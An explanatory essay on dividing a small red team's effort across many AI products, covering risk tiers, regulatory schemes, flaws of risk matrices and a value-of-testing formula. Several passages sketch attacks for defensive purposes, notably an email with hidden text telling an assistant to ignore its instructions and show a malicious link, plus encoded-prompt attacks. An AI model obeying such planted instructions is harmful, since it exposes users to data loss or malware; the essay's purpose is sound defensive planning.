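# How a small red team should divide its effort among many AI products

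## The problem: many AI products and few expert testers

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers or ordinary users of a system to find harmful failures before others do. The name comes from war games. Red pieces stood for the enemy in the Prussian army's tabletop exercises in the early nineteenth century, and red stood for the Soviet Union in the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this history and adds that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

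Expert red teaming is slow and covers one product at a time. A bank, a hospital group or a ministry may run hundreds of products with AI in them and employ perhaps half a dozen people who can attack such products well. Those people will not be able to test most of the products in any given year, so somebody has to decide which ones they test.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

Definitions of AI red teaming differ over how structured it is. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as unstructured testing, aimed at risks that standard evaluations might miss. Both descriptions fit, because an engagement (one planned expert test of one product or component)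 has a scope, a start and an end, but within those limits testers probe wherever the product seems weak.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. The testers first ask what harm a product could do, then work backwards to how someone might cause it. For example, if an assistant summarises a user's email, a scammer could send a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. Language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are processing, so the assistant may comply, and a user who clicks may lose data or install malware. Other tests involve no attacker, such as those in which the team has posed as users in distress, including one who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel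 and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone has worked to extract it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so anyone can compare different models' scores. But it covers only the harms its makers had already thought of. When OpenAI's outside testers tried GPT-4o's speech functions, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Probably nobody would have thought to write a benchmark for that beforehand, though it is easy to write one once the problem is known. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning testers' discoveries into automated evaluations as a normal part of the work. They would use people where a system is new and no trusted benchmark exists, and expect to rely more on established tests as those tests improve.

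An advantage of benchmarks is that they can measure how often a problem occurs. A tester who gets one harmful answer from a chatbot does not know how often other users would get it too. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. To examine gender bias in an image generator, they had to send each prompt 50 times and label the images by hand.

### Why the model is too small a unit

A red team should test the deployment, meaning one AI product in its real setting, with its model, instructions, tools, data, filters and users. Here, "product" means the same thing, and a "portfolio" is all the deployments one team is responsible for. Microsoft's team illustrates why the deployment matters with a language model that can serve as either a creative writing assistant or a summariser of patient records. The model's benchmark scores are the same in both cases, but an invented detail that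 is harmless in a novel may, in a patient's summary, reach the doctor who is choosing a dose.

AI products can also fail in parts other than the model. In one of the Microsoft engagements, testers found that a service that processed video with AI relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and that a specially made video file could make the service send requests to internal systems. The owners updated the tool and cut it off from the network. Questioning the model would not have exposed the problem. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) similarly write in *How Google Does It* that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions or reach sensitive information.

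Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers look for the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. They add that individually safe components can interact to make an unsafe system, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Testing the model alone can therefore make a product look safer or less safe than it is. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming still tests only the model. Microsoft's record looks better. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, bare models made up 24% of what the company's team had tested by late 2024, and the rest were apps and features, plugins, and the assistants Microsoft calls copilots.

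The model still matters. A small model that cannot read text in an encoding such as base64 is not vulnerable to instructions hidden in that encoding, so Bullwinkel and colleagues would not spend hours trying that attack. Products that use the same model also share its weaknesses, so some of what testers learn about one product applies to the others.

### Three decisions and two aims

A team with more AI products than it can test has to decide which ones to test, how deeply to test each, and when to re-test them. These decisions depend on each other. Spending two extra weeks on a medical chatbot leaves two fewer weeks for other products, and committing to re-test every product each spring may leave no time that year for new ones.

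They also depend on what the testing is for. One aim is to find flaws so that somebody can fix them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. Testers with this aim choose products where they expect trouble and where trouble would do the most harm. The other aim is to learn the state of the whole portfolio, including the parts that nobody tested. A justified statement about that state is called assurance, and a board or a regulator may care about it more than about any single flaw.

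The two aims call for testing different products. Suppose a team has a hundred products, tests the twenty that worry it most in one year, and finds serious flaws in ten. That is an excellent result for the first aim. But because the team picked those twenty for looking bad, it can't infer that half of the other eighty are flawed, or that they are sound. To learn about the eighty, it would have to test products that nobody suspects. Most of those tests might find nothing to fix, and a manager who counts flaws will see the time spent on them as wasted.

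### The scale of the mismatch

Microsoft has published the most about the size of the task. It set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to find conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that over those years the company was building many more AI products, and each one offered more to attack because models had begun to handle images and sound, call on tools and act for their users. They write that fully manual testing had become impractical, and the team automated part of the work.

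The pace has risen since. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and more than 100 in 2025, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). But from July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or roughly 25 for every red-team operation. The ratio is rough because the two periods only half overlap, one operation can cover several products, and many of the reviews concerned a single feature. Even so, the figures strongly suggest that the central team red-teams less than half of what Microsoft ships.

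Money alone would not close the gap. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft acknowledges that many of the riskiest failures require specialist, regional or language knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. It now funds 18 university labs that study such failures.

Governments have the same problem with fewer specialists. The US federal inventory of AI uses for 2025 has 3,611 entries, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* uses a higher figure for 2024 and so reports slower growth. The total only loosely measures how much AI is running, because it includes projects that have not started and others that have ended, which make up about 9% of the list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across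 the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were pilots or had yet to reach deployment. Some of the growth also comes from fuller reporting. A NASA spokeswoman said that this, and not any major change in use, explained the agency's rise from 18 entries to 425.

The count also misses a lot, partly because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. For ordinary commercial software, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, calls it "impracticable" to demand an entry for every use. It lets agencies certify such uses on a form instead, unless they fall into the "high-impact" class. So a federal red team would first have to find out what its portfolio contains. It would also struggle to recruit. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical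 jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills, which can include much besides the ability to attack an AI system.

### What laboratories say about choosing targets

Companies have published much more about how they red-team a product than about how they choose which products to red-team. Microsoft's central team handles the systems and models with the "highest risk" before release, while product teams red-team their own work with tools and guidance from the experts. In 2024, the central team's work included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, the company's cloud offering of OpenAI models, and every release in Microsoft's own Phi family. More recently, Microsoft has described the team's remit as "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". The company also has employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release to determine which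 requirements apply to it. This is the closest thing to a public rule for sorting products, but it doesn't determine how much expert time each one gets.

Google's testers begin by defining an attacker's abilities and goals, drawing on threat intelligence and on a view of where the company is building AI into its products. OpenAI uses threat modelling to help decide which subjects testers should cover. For GPT-4 these included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 they leaned towards misinformation and bias. Both methods help a team plan its tests once it has chosen a product, but not decide which product to test.

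The research literature has a similar gap. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. They would have a team use that stage to estimate what each asset is worth to the organisation and how likely an attack on it is. The companies that describe how they choose targets also do not explain how to rank two products that both count as high risk, how many weeks to spend on the higher-ranked one, or what should prompt a retest of a product that passed last year. They may well have rules for these decisions, but smaller organisations cannot copy them because they are not public.

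### An invented portfolio

Arguments about dividing effort are easier to judge with numbers attached. The portfolio below is invented, and its figures describe no real organisation.

The organisation has sorted its 120 deployments into risk tiers based on the harm they could cause, and each product's tier determines how much scrutiny it gets. There are 12 deployments in the high tier, 36 in the medium tier and 72 in the low tier. The red team has three pairs of experts, and each pair can spend 40 weeks a year on testing, so the annual budget is 120 pair-weeks.

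The team is looking for serious flaws, weaknesses that would cause the organisation to change, limit or withdraw a product if it knew of them. The detection rate is the chance that a test finds a serious flaw that is present. After t pair-weeks of work it is

D(t) = 1 − exp(−0.4t)

The formula assumes that the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour stays the same for as long as the flaw is hidden. A flaw then remains hidden through any single pair-week with probability exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so testers find about a third of the remaining flaws in each additional pair-week. Real flaws are less regular, with some found in minutes and others only after months. The value 0.4 was chosen for convenience and has no data behind it.

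| Pair-weeks per test | Detection rate | Tests the team can run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (light check) | 18% | 240 |
| 1 | 33% | 120 |
| 2 | 55% | 60 |
| 4 (full engagement) | 80% | 30 |
| 8 | 96% | 15 |

At 30 full engagements a year, the team can test a quarter of its portfolio. Testing every product in turn would take four years, and by then the first ones might well be running on different models. At the same rate, the team would need 120 years to test the federal inventory. Even full engagements also miss one in five serious flaws.

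The team could instead give every product a light check. That would take 60 pair-weeks, half the year, and would miss about four flaws in five, but it would leave time for 15 full engagements. Or the team could start with a full engagement for each of the 12 high-tier products. Those would take 48 pair-weeks, and the remaining 72 would cover 18 of the 36 medium-tier products and none in the low tier. This second plan depends on sorting the products correctly, because the team would never test a dangerous product placed in the low tier.

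## Sorting products into risk tiers

To sort products by risk, an organisation lists them, records some facts about each one, combines those facts into a score or a rule, uses the result to assign each product a tier, and decides how much scrutiny each tier gets. These steps don't need expert testers, but a mistake in an early step carries through to the last.

The first step is to list the AI products, because nobody can test a product they don't know about. OMB's instructions to federal agencies are a useful model. Agencies list AI that is in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired. They include AI they bought as well as AI they built, and AI inside other systems. With a few exceptions, such as basic research, agencies should include anything they are unsure about. Each entry records the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it outputs, who supplied it and whether it involves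 personal information.

Some of these facts are risk factors, which make serious harm more likely or worse. A red team needs a few that OMB's form has no field for, such as whether the product reads material written by strangers and what it can do without a person's approval. A scammer could do more harm through an assistant that reads incoming email and can send it than through one that only checks spelling.

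Organisations commonly combine the factors in two ways. They can use a scorecard, which gives each factor a number and adds or multiplies the numbers, or a rule, under which a single condition can decide the tier. For example, a rule might put any product that advises on medical treatment in the high tier. The organisation then has to decide what each tier receives. In the invented organisation, suppose the red team runs a full engagement on every high-tier product each year and chooses among the medium-tier products for its remaining time, while the owners of low-tier products run their own checks.

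### Three official schemes

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for banks on managing model risk, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Under the new guidance, a bank considers each model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

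The bank determines a model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. It then considers materiality alongside inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. A simple statistical model that values a bank's whole mortgage book has high materiality and low inherent risk, while a complex model that forecasts demand in the staff canteen has low materiality and high inherent risk.

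If a model is immaterial, the bank may just keep track of it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models call for "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight", but the regulators set no number of tiers and no formula. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators may still act if poor management of its models leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) as "novel and rapidly evolving", which leaves out the chatbots and assistants that a red team is most likely to be testing. A bank can apply the idea of materiality to them, but it has to work out the details itself.

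OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, is binding on federal agencies and in effect sorts their AI into two classes. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that affects rights or safety in a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant way. It can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding on benefits. An agency that thinks one of its uses is an exception has to explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

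For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals to the people affected and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI must review the impact assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or get in the way of critical operations.

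The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes, according to the European Commission's website. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, including risk assessment, logging, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit. The Act has disclosure rules for chatbots and some AI-generated content, and no rules for the rest, which make up the vast majority of systems in use.

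A company can exempt a system on that list by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that systems that profile people never qualify. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company that uses the exemption must still register the system and document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see the document.

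The same regulation, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The boundary of the high-risk class is still partly unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

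| | SR 26-2 (US banks) | M-25-21 (US agencies) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The model's importance to the bank, and its inherent risk | The AI's part in decisions about rights and safety | The system's intended use, or its role in a product's safety |
| Classes | No fixed number | High-impact or not | Banned, high-risk, transparency, minimal |
| What follows | Oversight in proportion to materiality | Seven minimum practices, or the agency stops using the AI | A ban, strict duties, disclosure or nothing |
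| Force | Not enforceable | Binding, with a deadline of April 2026 | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |

Different rules can put the same product in different risk tiers. A tool that sorts CVs is high-risk in the EU. A US agency would have to presume it high-impact, but could argue that the tool's ranking is not a principal basis for its hiring decisions. Under SR 26-2, model risk means the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank might well call the tool immaterial. If the tool ran on a generative model, SR 26-2 would not cover it.

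None of the three schemes sorts products by what an attacker could do with them. The email assistant that obeys a scammer's hidden instructions makes no decisions about anyone's rights, and its job isn't on the American or European list. A red team that adopted one of these schemes unchanged would probably rank that assistant near the bottom. The team can borrow the lists of sensitive uses, but it needs to add factors for what a product reads, what it can access and what it can do.

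### Scores that rank products the wrong way round

The official schemes describe their classes in words, but many organisations use numbers, often in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) examines one in a draft security standard for industrial control systems. Users rated likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiplied the two.

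The difficulty is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Braband notes that the labels could just as well be letters, and asks what B times C would mean.

Multiplying such ratings can put products in the wrong order. Suppose the invented organisation rates how many harmful incidents a product causes in a year: 1 for fewer than one, 2 for one to ten, 3 for ten to a hundred, and so on in tenfold steps up to 5. It rates the cost of each incident the same way, from 1 for under $100 to 5 for over $100,000. Two of its products come out like this:

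| Product | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Score | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication adviser | 0.5 (rated 1) | $600,000 (rated 5) | 1 × 5 = 5 | $300,000 |
| Travel-booking assistant | 40 (rated 3) | $500 (rated 2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | $20,000 |

The travel assistant gets the higher score, although the medication adviser does 15 times as much harm.

Adding the ratings would put this pair in the right order, with 6 for the adviser and 5 for the assistant. Each step on these scales is a tenfold increase, so adding ratings is roughly like multiplying the real quantities. But the bands are so wide that addition can also misrank products. A product with 11 incidents a year at $1,100 each does about $12,000 of harm, and one with 95 incidents at $9,500 each does about $900,000, yet both get a 3 on each scale. A product with 95 incidents at $950 each gets a 3 and a 2, so it ranks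 below the $12,000 product even though it does about seven times as much harm.

Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When severe hazards tend to be rare, a matrix can do worse than chance. AI portfolios may well have this pattern, since organisations are likely to put their strongest controls on the products that could do the most damage.

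*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that uses a risk matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second is rated high because it spills ten pounds at a time. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, while the second loses ten.

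Krisper would abandon matrices and have people estimate risks as ranges in real units, to show how unsure they are. That is better in principle, but few organisations know how often their chatbots cause harm, and an honest range might run from one incident a year to a thousand. Krisper would answer that a matrix only hides this uncertainty, which is true, but a team with 120 such ranges still has to sort its products. Braband would keep matrices because they are widely used in security, but drop the arithmetic.

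Dropping the arithmetic seems right for a small team. OMB's list and the EU's both work without it, because a single sensitive use puts a system in the upper class, or at least creates a presumption that it belongs there. Under such a rule, the medication adviser goes into the high tier whatever its likelihood rating, but the high tier also fills up quickly.

### No order within a tier

Even when every product is in the right tier, the team still has to choose among products in the same tier. Full engagements for the 12 high-tier products take 48 of the 120 pair-weeks, which leaves time for only 18 of the 36 medium-tier products. The tiers don't help the team choose those 18, because all 36 are rated the same.

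Sorting products into tiers also doesn't show the team which high-tier product to test first, which matters if a tester leaves in March or the first engagement overruns. Krisper points out that the top class of a matrix can hold risks that are orders of magnitude apart, because there is no higher class to separate them. The medication adviser might share its tier with a product that could do a hundred times as much harm.

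Cox argues that nobody can allocate resources effectively from a risk matrix's categories alone. In testing, another reason is that a tier reflects how much harm a product could do, not how much a test would help. Experts who have attacked a high-tier product three years running may have little left to find, while a week's work on a new medium-tier product may expose a serious flaw. Ranking products by the expected benefit of a test would account for this, but it requires estimates that assigning tiers does not.

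The high tier can also be too large for the team to cover. If a cautious rule put 31 products in it, full engagements for all of them would take 124 pair-weeks, slightly more than the team has. If the team moved the boundary to fit its available time, the label "high" would partly reflect how many testers the organisation employs, and a manager might wrongly conclude that somebody had judged a medium-tier product safe enough to wait.

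Wherever the boundary between tiers falls, a small change in a rating can matter a great deal. Krisper describes how, in the car industry's safety standard, lowering one borderline score can move a component down a class and halve the development effort. Braband's draft standard set the tolerable risk at 4 without giving a justification.

### The federal deadline of April 2026

M-25-21 provided a large public test of a boundary like this. Agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 AI uses (12%) as high-impact, according to Government Executive. In 2024, the two categories that "high-impact" replaced covered about 16% of uses. The share varied widely between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses overall but classed very few as high-impact.

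Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fell under one of OMB's presumptions. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) confirms that the count of 445 excludes these uses. Including them would have made the class about a quarter larger. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified the decision by saying that the AI was not a "principal basis" for anything, a test she considers "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials would probably find that question easier to answer, but it would also make many more uses high-impact, and agencies would have to apply all seven practices to each.

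Some agencies changed their entries as the deadline arrived. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not respond. VA filled in the risk-management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them because agencies have to report on the practices only for fully deployed uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The State Department retired a high-impact use that had been a pilot.

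FedScoop gives no motive for these changes, and all of them could be innocent. OMB told agencies to withdraw tools that had not met the requirements. The new label for the Copilot products may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But someone reading the inventory can see only that an entry changed, not whether the agency made a product safer, corrected a mistake or relabelled a product that still needed testing.

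We also can't say how common such changes were. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop wrote. The consolidated file was last updated on 14 April, and it is unclear whether the 445 were counted before or after the reclassifications.

A company's red team should expect similar movement. When a product moves from the high tier to the medium tier, its owner no longer has to prepare for an engagement or fix what the testers find, and the testers gain four pair-weeks for other work. Borderline products can therefore drift downwards without anyone acting in bad faith.

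### The case for tiers, and how to check them

Despite these faults, sorting products into tiers takes little time. If a product's owner and a reviewer spend a combined half hour answering factual questions about it, sorting all 120 products takes 60 hours. That is less than one pair-week (two people working for a week), and the testers don't have to do it. A light check of every product would take 60 pair-weeks of expert work.

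Tiers are also easy to explain. A product's owner can see which answer put it in the high tier and dispute that answer. An auditor can check a year later whether the product really had no access to customer data. This works best when the questions are about facts. Anyone can verify whether a product reads email from outside the organisation, but two careful people may disagree about whether it is "a principal basis for decisions". The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) makes a similar practical case for risk matrices, arguing that they present complicated information concisely and can produce timely results in a workshop. He also concedes that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

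Tiers are also useful for setting a minimum level of testing. If every high-tier product must get an engagement each year, the team can't skip the medication adviser just because it found something more interesting to attack. Most arguments against tiers are about using them to rank products, and apply much less to using them to decide which products the team must not skip.

That use still depends on the tier assignments being right, so someone independent should re-check some of them. All three official schemes have provisions that could help with this. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer revisit any decision that a use is not high-impact. The EU requires companies to write down why they exempted a system, so that an authority can examine their reasons. The US bank regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence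 to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

In the invented organisation, a reviewer from outside the product teams could re-check 12 of the 72 low-tier products each year, chosen at random so that the results are evidence about the other 60. The reviewer would try each product for half a day, check what it is connected to and assign a tier before seeing the original one. This would take 48 hours, a little over half a pair-week. The reviewer should also look at every product that moved down a tier during the year, since there will be few of them and each now gets less scrutiny.

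If the reviewer would put three of the 12 in a higher tier, the questions or the rule probably misplaced other products too. The organisation should fix the questions or the rule and sort the low tier again before planning the year's tests. Each product that moves into the high tier needs four pair-weeks, which means one fewer engagement for the medium tier.

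## What a test of one product is worth

To choose between two products, a team has to ask how much harm a test of each would prevent. A test prevents harm only if the product has a serious flaw, the testers find it, and the organisation acts on the finding before the flaw hurts anyone. The value of a test is therefore

V = p × D × a × h

where p is the chance that the product has a serious flaw, D is the detection rate, a is the chance that the organisation acts on a finding in time, and h is the harm that acting avoids. The harm can be in dollars or any other unit, as long as the team uses the same unit for every product. Multiplying makes sense here, as it did not with 1-to-5 ratings, because p, D and a are probabilities and h is a quantity.

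Suppose the invented organisation is considering a full engagement, with a detection rate of 0.8, for each of three products. X is a high-tier loan adviser that the team has attacked three years running, so the testers doubt there is much left to find. Y is a new medium-tier assistant that reads email from outside the organisation. Z is an old high-tier customer-service agent. It almost certainly has a serious flaw, but its supplier has gone out of business and nobody on staff knows how to change it.

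| Product | Harm | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of acting in time | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Y | 40 | 30% | 90% | 8.6 |
| Z | 100 | 95% | 10% | 7.6 |

Y comes first, although its possible harm is the smallest. If the team started with the high tier, X and Z would get engagements automatically, and Y might be one of the 18 medium-tier products that get none.

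Deciding whether to keep Z running is more useful than testing it. The organisation already expects 95 units of harm from Z (95% of 100), and could avoid all of it by switching Z off today, though it would lose whatever Z is useful for. Testing Z first would take four pair-weeks to confirm what everyone suspects. If a new supplier took Z over and raised the chance of acting in time to 90%, a test would be worth 68, far more than a test of X or Y.

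The order also depends on guesses. X would rank above Y if its chance of a flaw were 13% instead of 5%, and few teams could tell those two chances apart. The formula is more reliable when the values differ by a factor of ten than when they differ by a factor of two.

### Tests that cannot change a decision

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. For a test, it is the difference between how well a person can expect to do by choosing after the test and by choosing now. If the person would make the same choice whatever the test showed, the difference is zero and the test is worth nothing.

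For example, take an unreleased product with a 5% chance of a flaw that would do 100 units of harm. The owner can launch it or hold it back. A test would find the flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. What the test is worth depends on the benefit of launching:

| Benefit of launching | Choice without a test | Choice after a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Launch | Launch whatever the result | 0 |
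| 20 | Launch | Launch only if the result is clean | 3.2 |
| 3 | Hold back | Launch only if the result is clean | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | Hold back | Hold back whatever the result | 0 |

With a benefit of 20, launching untested is worth 20 minus 5 units of expected harm, or 15. If the team tests first, it has a 4% chance of finding the flaw, in which case the owner holds the product back. Otherwise the owner launches, with a 1% chance overall of launching a flaw that the testers missed. Testing first is therefore worth 0.96 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.2, so the test adds 3.2. The formula for V gives the same answer if h is 80, the 100 units of harm minus the 20 of benefit that the owner gives up by holding the product back.

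The owner would launch with a benefit of 150 even if the flaw were confirmed, and would not launch with a benefit of 0.5 even after a clean result, because too much risk would remain. When the benefit is 3, the test is valuable because a clean result allows a launch that the owner would otherwise have cancelled. V leaves out this value because it is based on the assumption that the product will run unless somebody finds a problem. That assumption is reasonable for products already in use, but a team should count the benefit of a clean result when an owner is waiting for permission to release.

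Before an engagement, a tester can check whether the results could change any decision by asking the product's owner what they would do about a serious flaw. The answer may be "nothing" if the product is due to close next month, or if the board has promised it to a customer regardless. But an owner who would ignore a hypothetical flaw may well change their mind after watching someone extract customer records. The result could also affect decisions about other products, or help a manager get a budget for repairs. If nobody can name a decision that might change, the team should test something else.

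### The case for testing the riskiest products first

Many people would skip these estimates and test the riskiest products first. That order prevents the most harm if, as they argue, the organisation knows which products are riskiest, those products are the most likely to contain flaws that matter, the testers can find the flaws, and the owners will fix them.

An organisation may not know which products are riskiest. Scores can put products in the wrong order, and "riskiest" can mean having the most possible harm or the most expected harm, which is the possible harm times the chance of a flaw. X and Z tie for the most possible harm, but Z has the most expected harm at 95, followed by Y at 12 and X at 5. A history of incidents can also mislead, because the owner may have repaired the product since.

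The most dangerous products aren't always the most likely to have flaws left to find, and X probably has few. The chance of a flaw also depends on what the model can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest skipping encoded attacks on models that can't read them, and suggest that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need testing for that risk. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may have made them easier to manipulate. An estimate of a product's chance of flaws is therefore out of date once its owner switches to a stronger model.

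The detection rate also varies between products. Sinha and colleagues note that some AI failures appear only in rare or critical situations, and that it is often unclear how to look for them. A team that finds 80% of the flaws in an office assistant might find a much smaller share in a system that fails only during an emergency. Engagements take different amounts of work too, so a team should divide each one's V by the pair-weeks it takes.

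The assumption that owners will fix what testers find is probably the weakest. Even in conventional software, where the repair is often a small code change, organisations are slow. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon's finding that, across more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, only 26% of the vulnerabilities they had from a US government list of those attackers are known to use were fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. If the chance that Y's owner acts in time were 26% instead of 90%, testing Y would be worth 2.5 and Y would drop to last place.

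Attackers are also getting faster. They can study a supplier's published fix to work out what was broken. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the Mythos model crashed the system with 18 of 21 kernel bugs and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix is exposed for most of that time.

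AI flaws can be harder still to repair, because many of the best-known ones have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers for over a decade, with little progress in making the classifiers robust. They recommend surrounding an insecure model with other safeguards. An owner who can't stop an assistant from obeying hidden instructions may still be able to stop it from sending email, so an estimate of a test's worth should include the chance that the owner will limit the product or repair it.

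Despite these objections, the rule can work well. If D and a are about the same for every product, ranking by expected harm gives the same order as ranking by V. How much a team loses by using the simpler ranking depends on how much D and a vary. There is good evidence on this from another field.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it drew up a main list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported rates, and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, software chose at random which ones to inspect.

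Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used that random choice as an experiment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Because the inspected workplaces were chosen from the list at random, later differences in injuries between them and the rest were probably due to the inspections. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

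The researchers then asked how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. They used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and, separately, how many an inspection there would prevent. Choosing the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries would have prevented up to twice as many as OSHA's programme did, and choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

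The simple rule did nearly as well here. When Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison on the lists for 2007 to 2010, it came out slightly ahead, though the margins of error were too wide to say which rule was better. A likely reason the simple rule did so well is that inspections reduced injuries by a roughly similar proportion in many workplaces, so the places with the most injuries had the most to gain.

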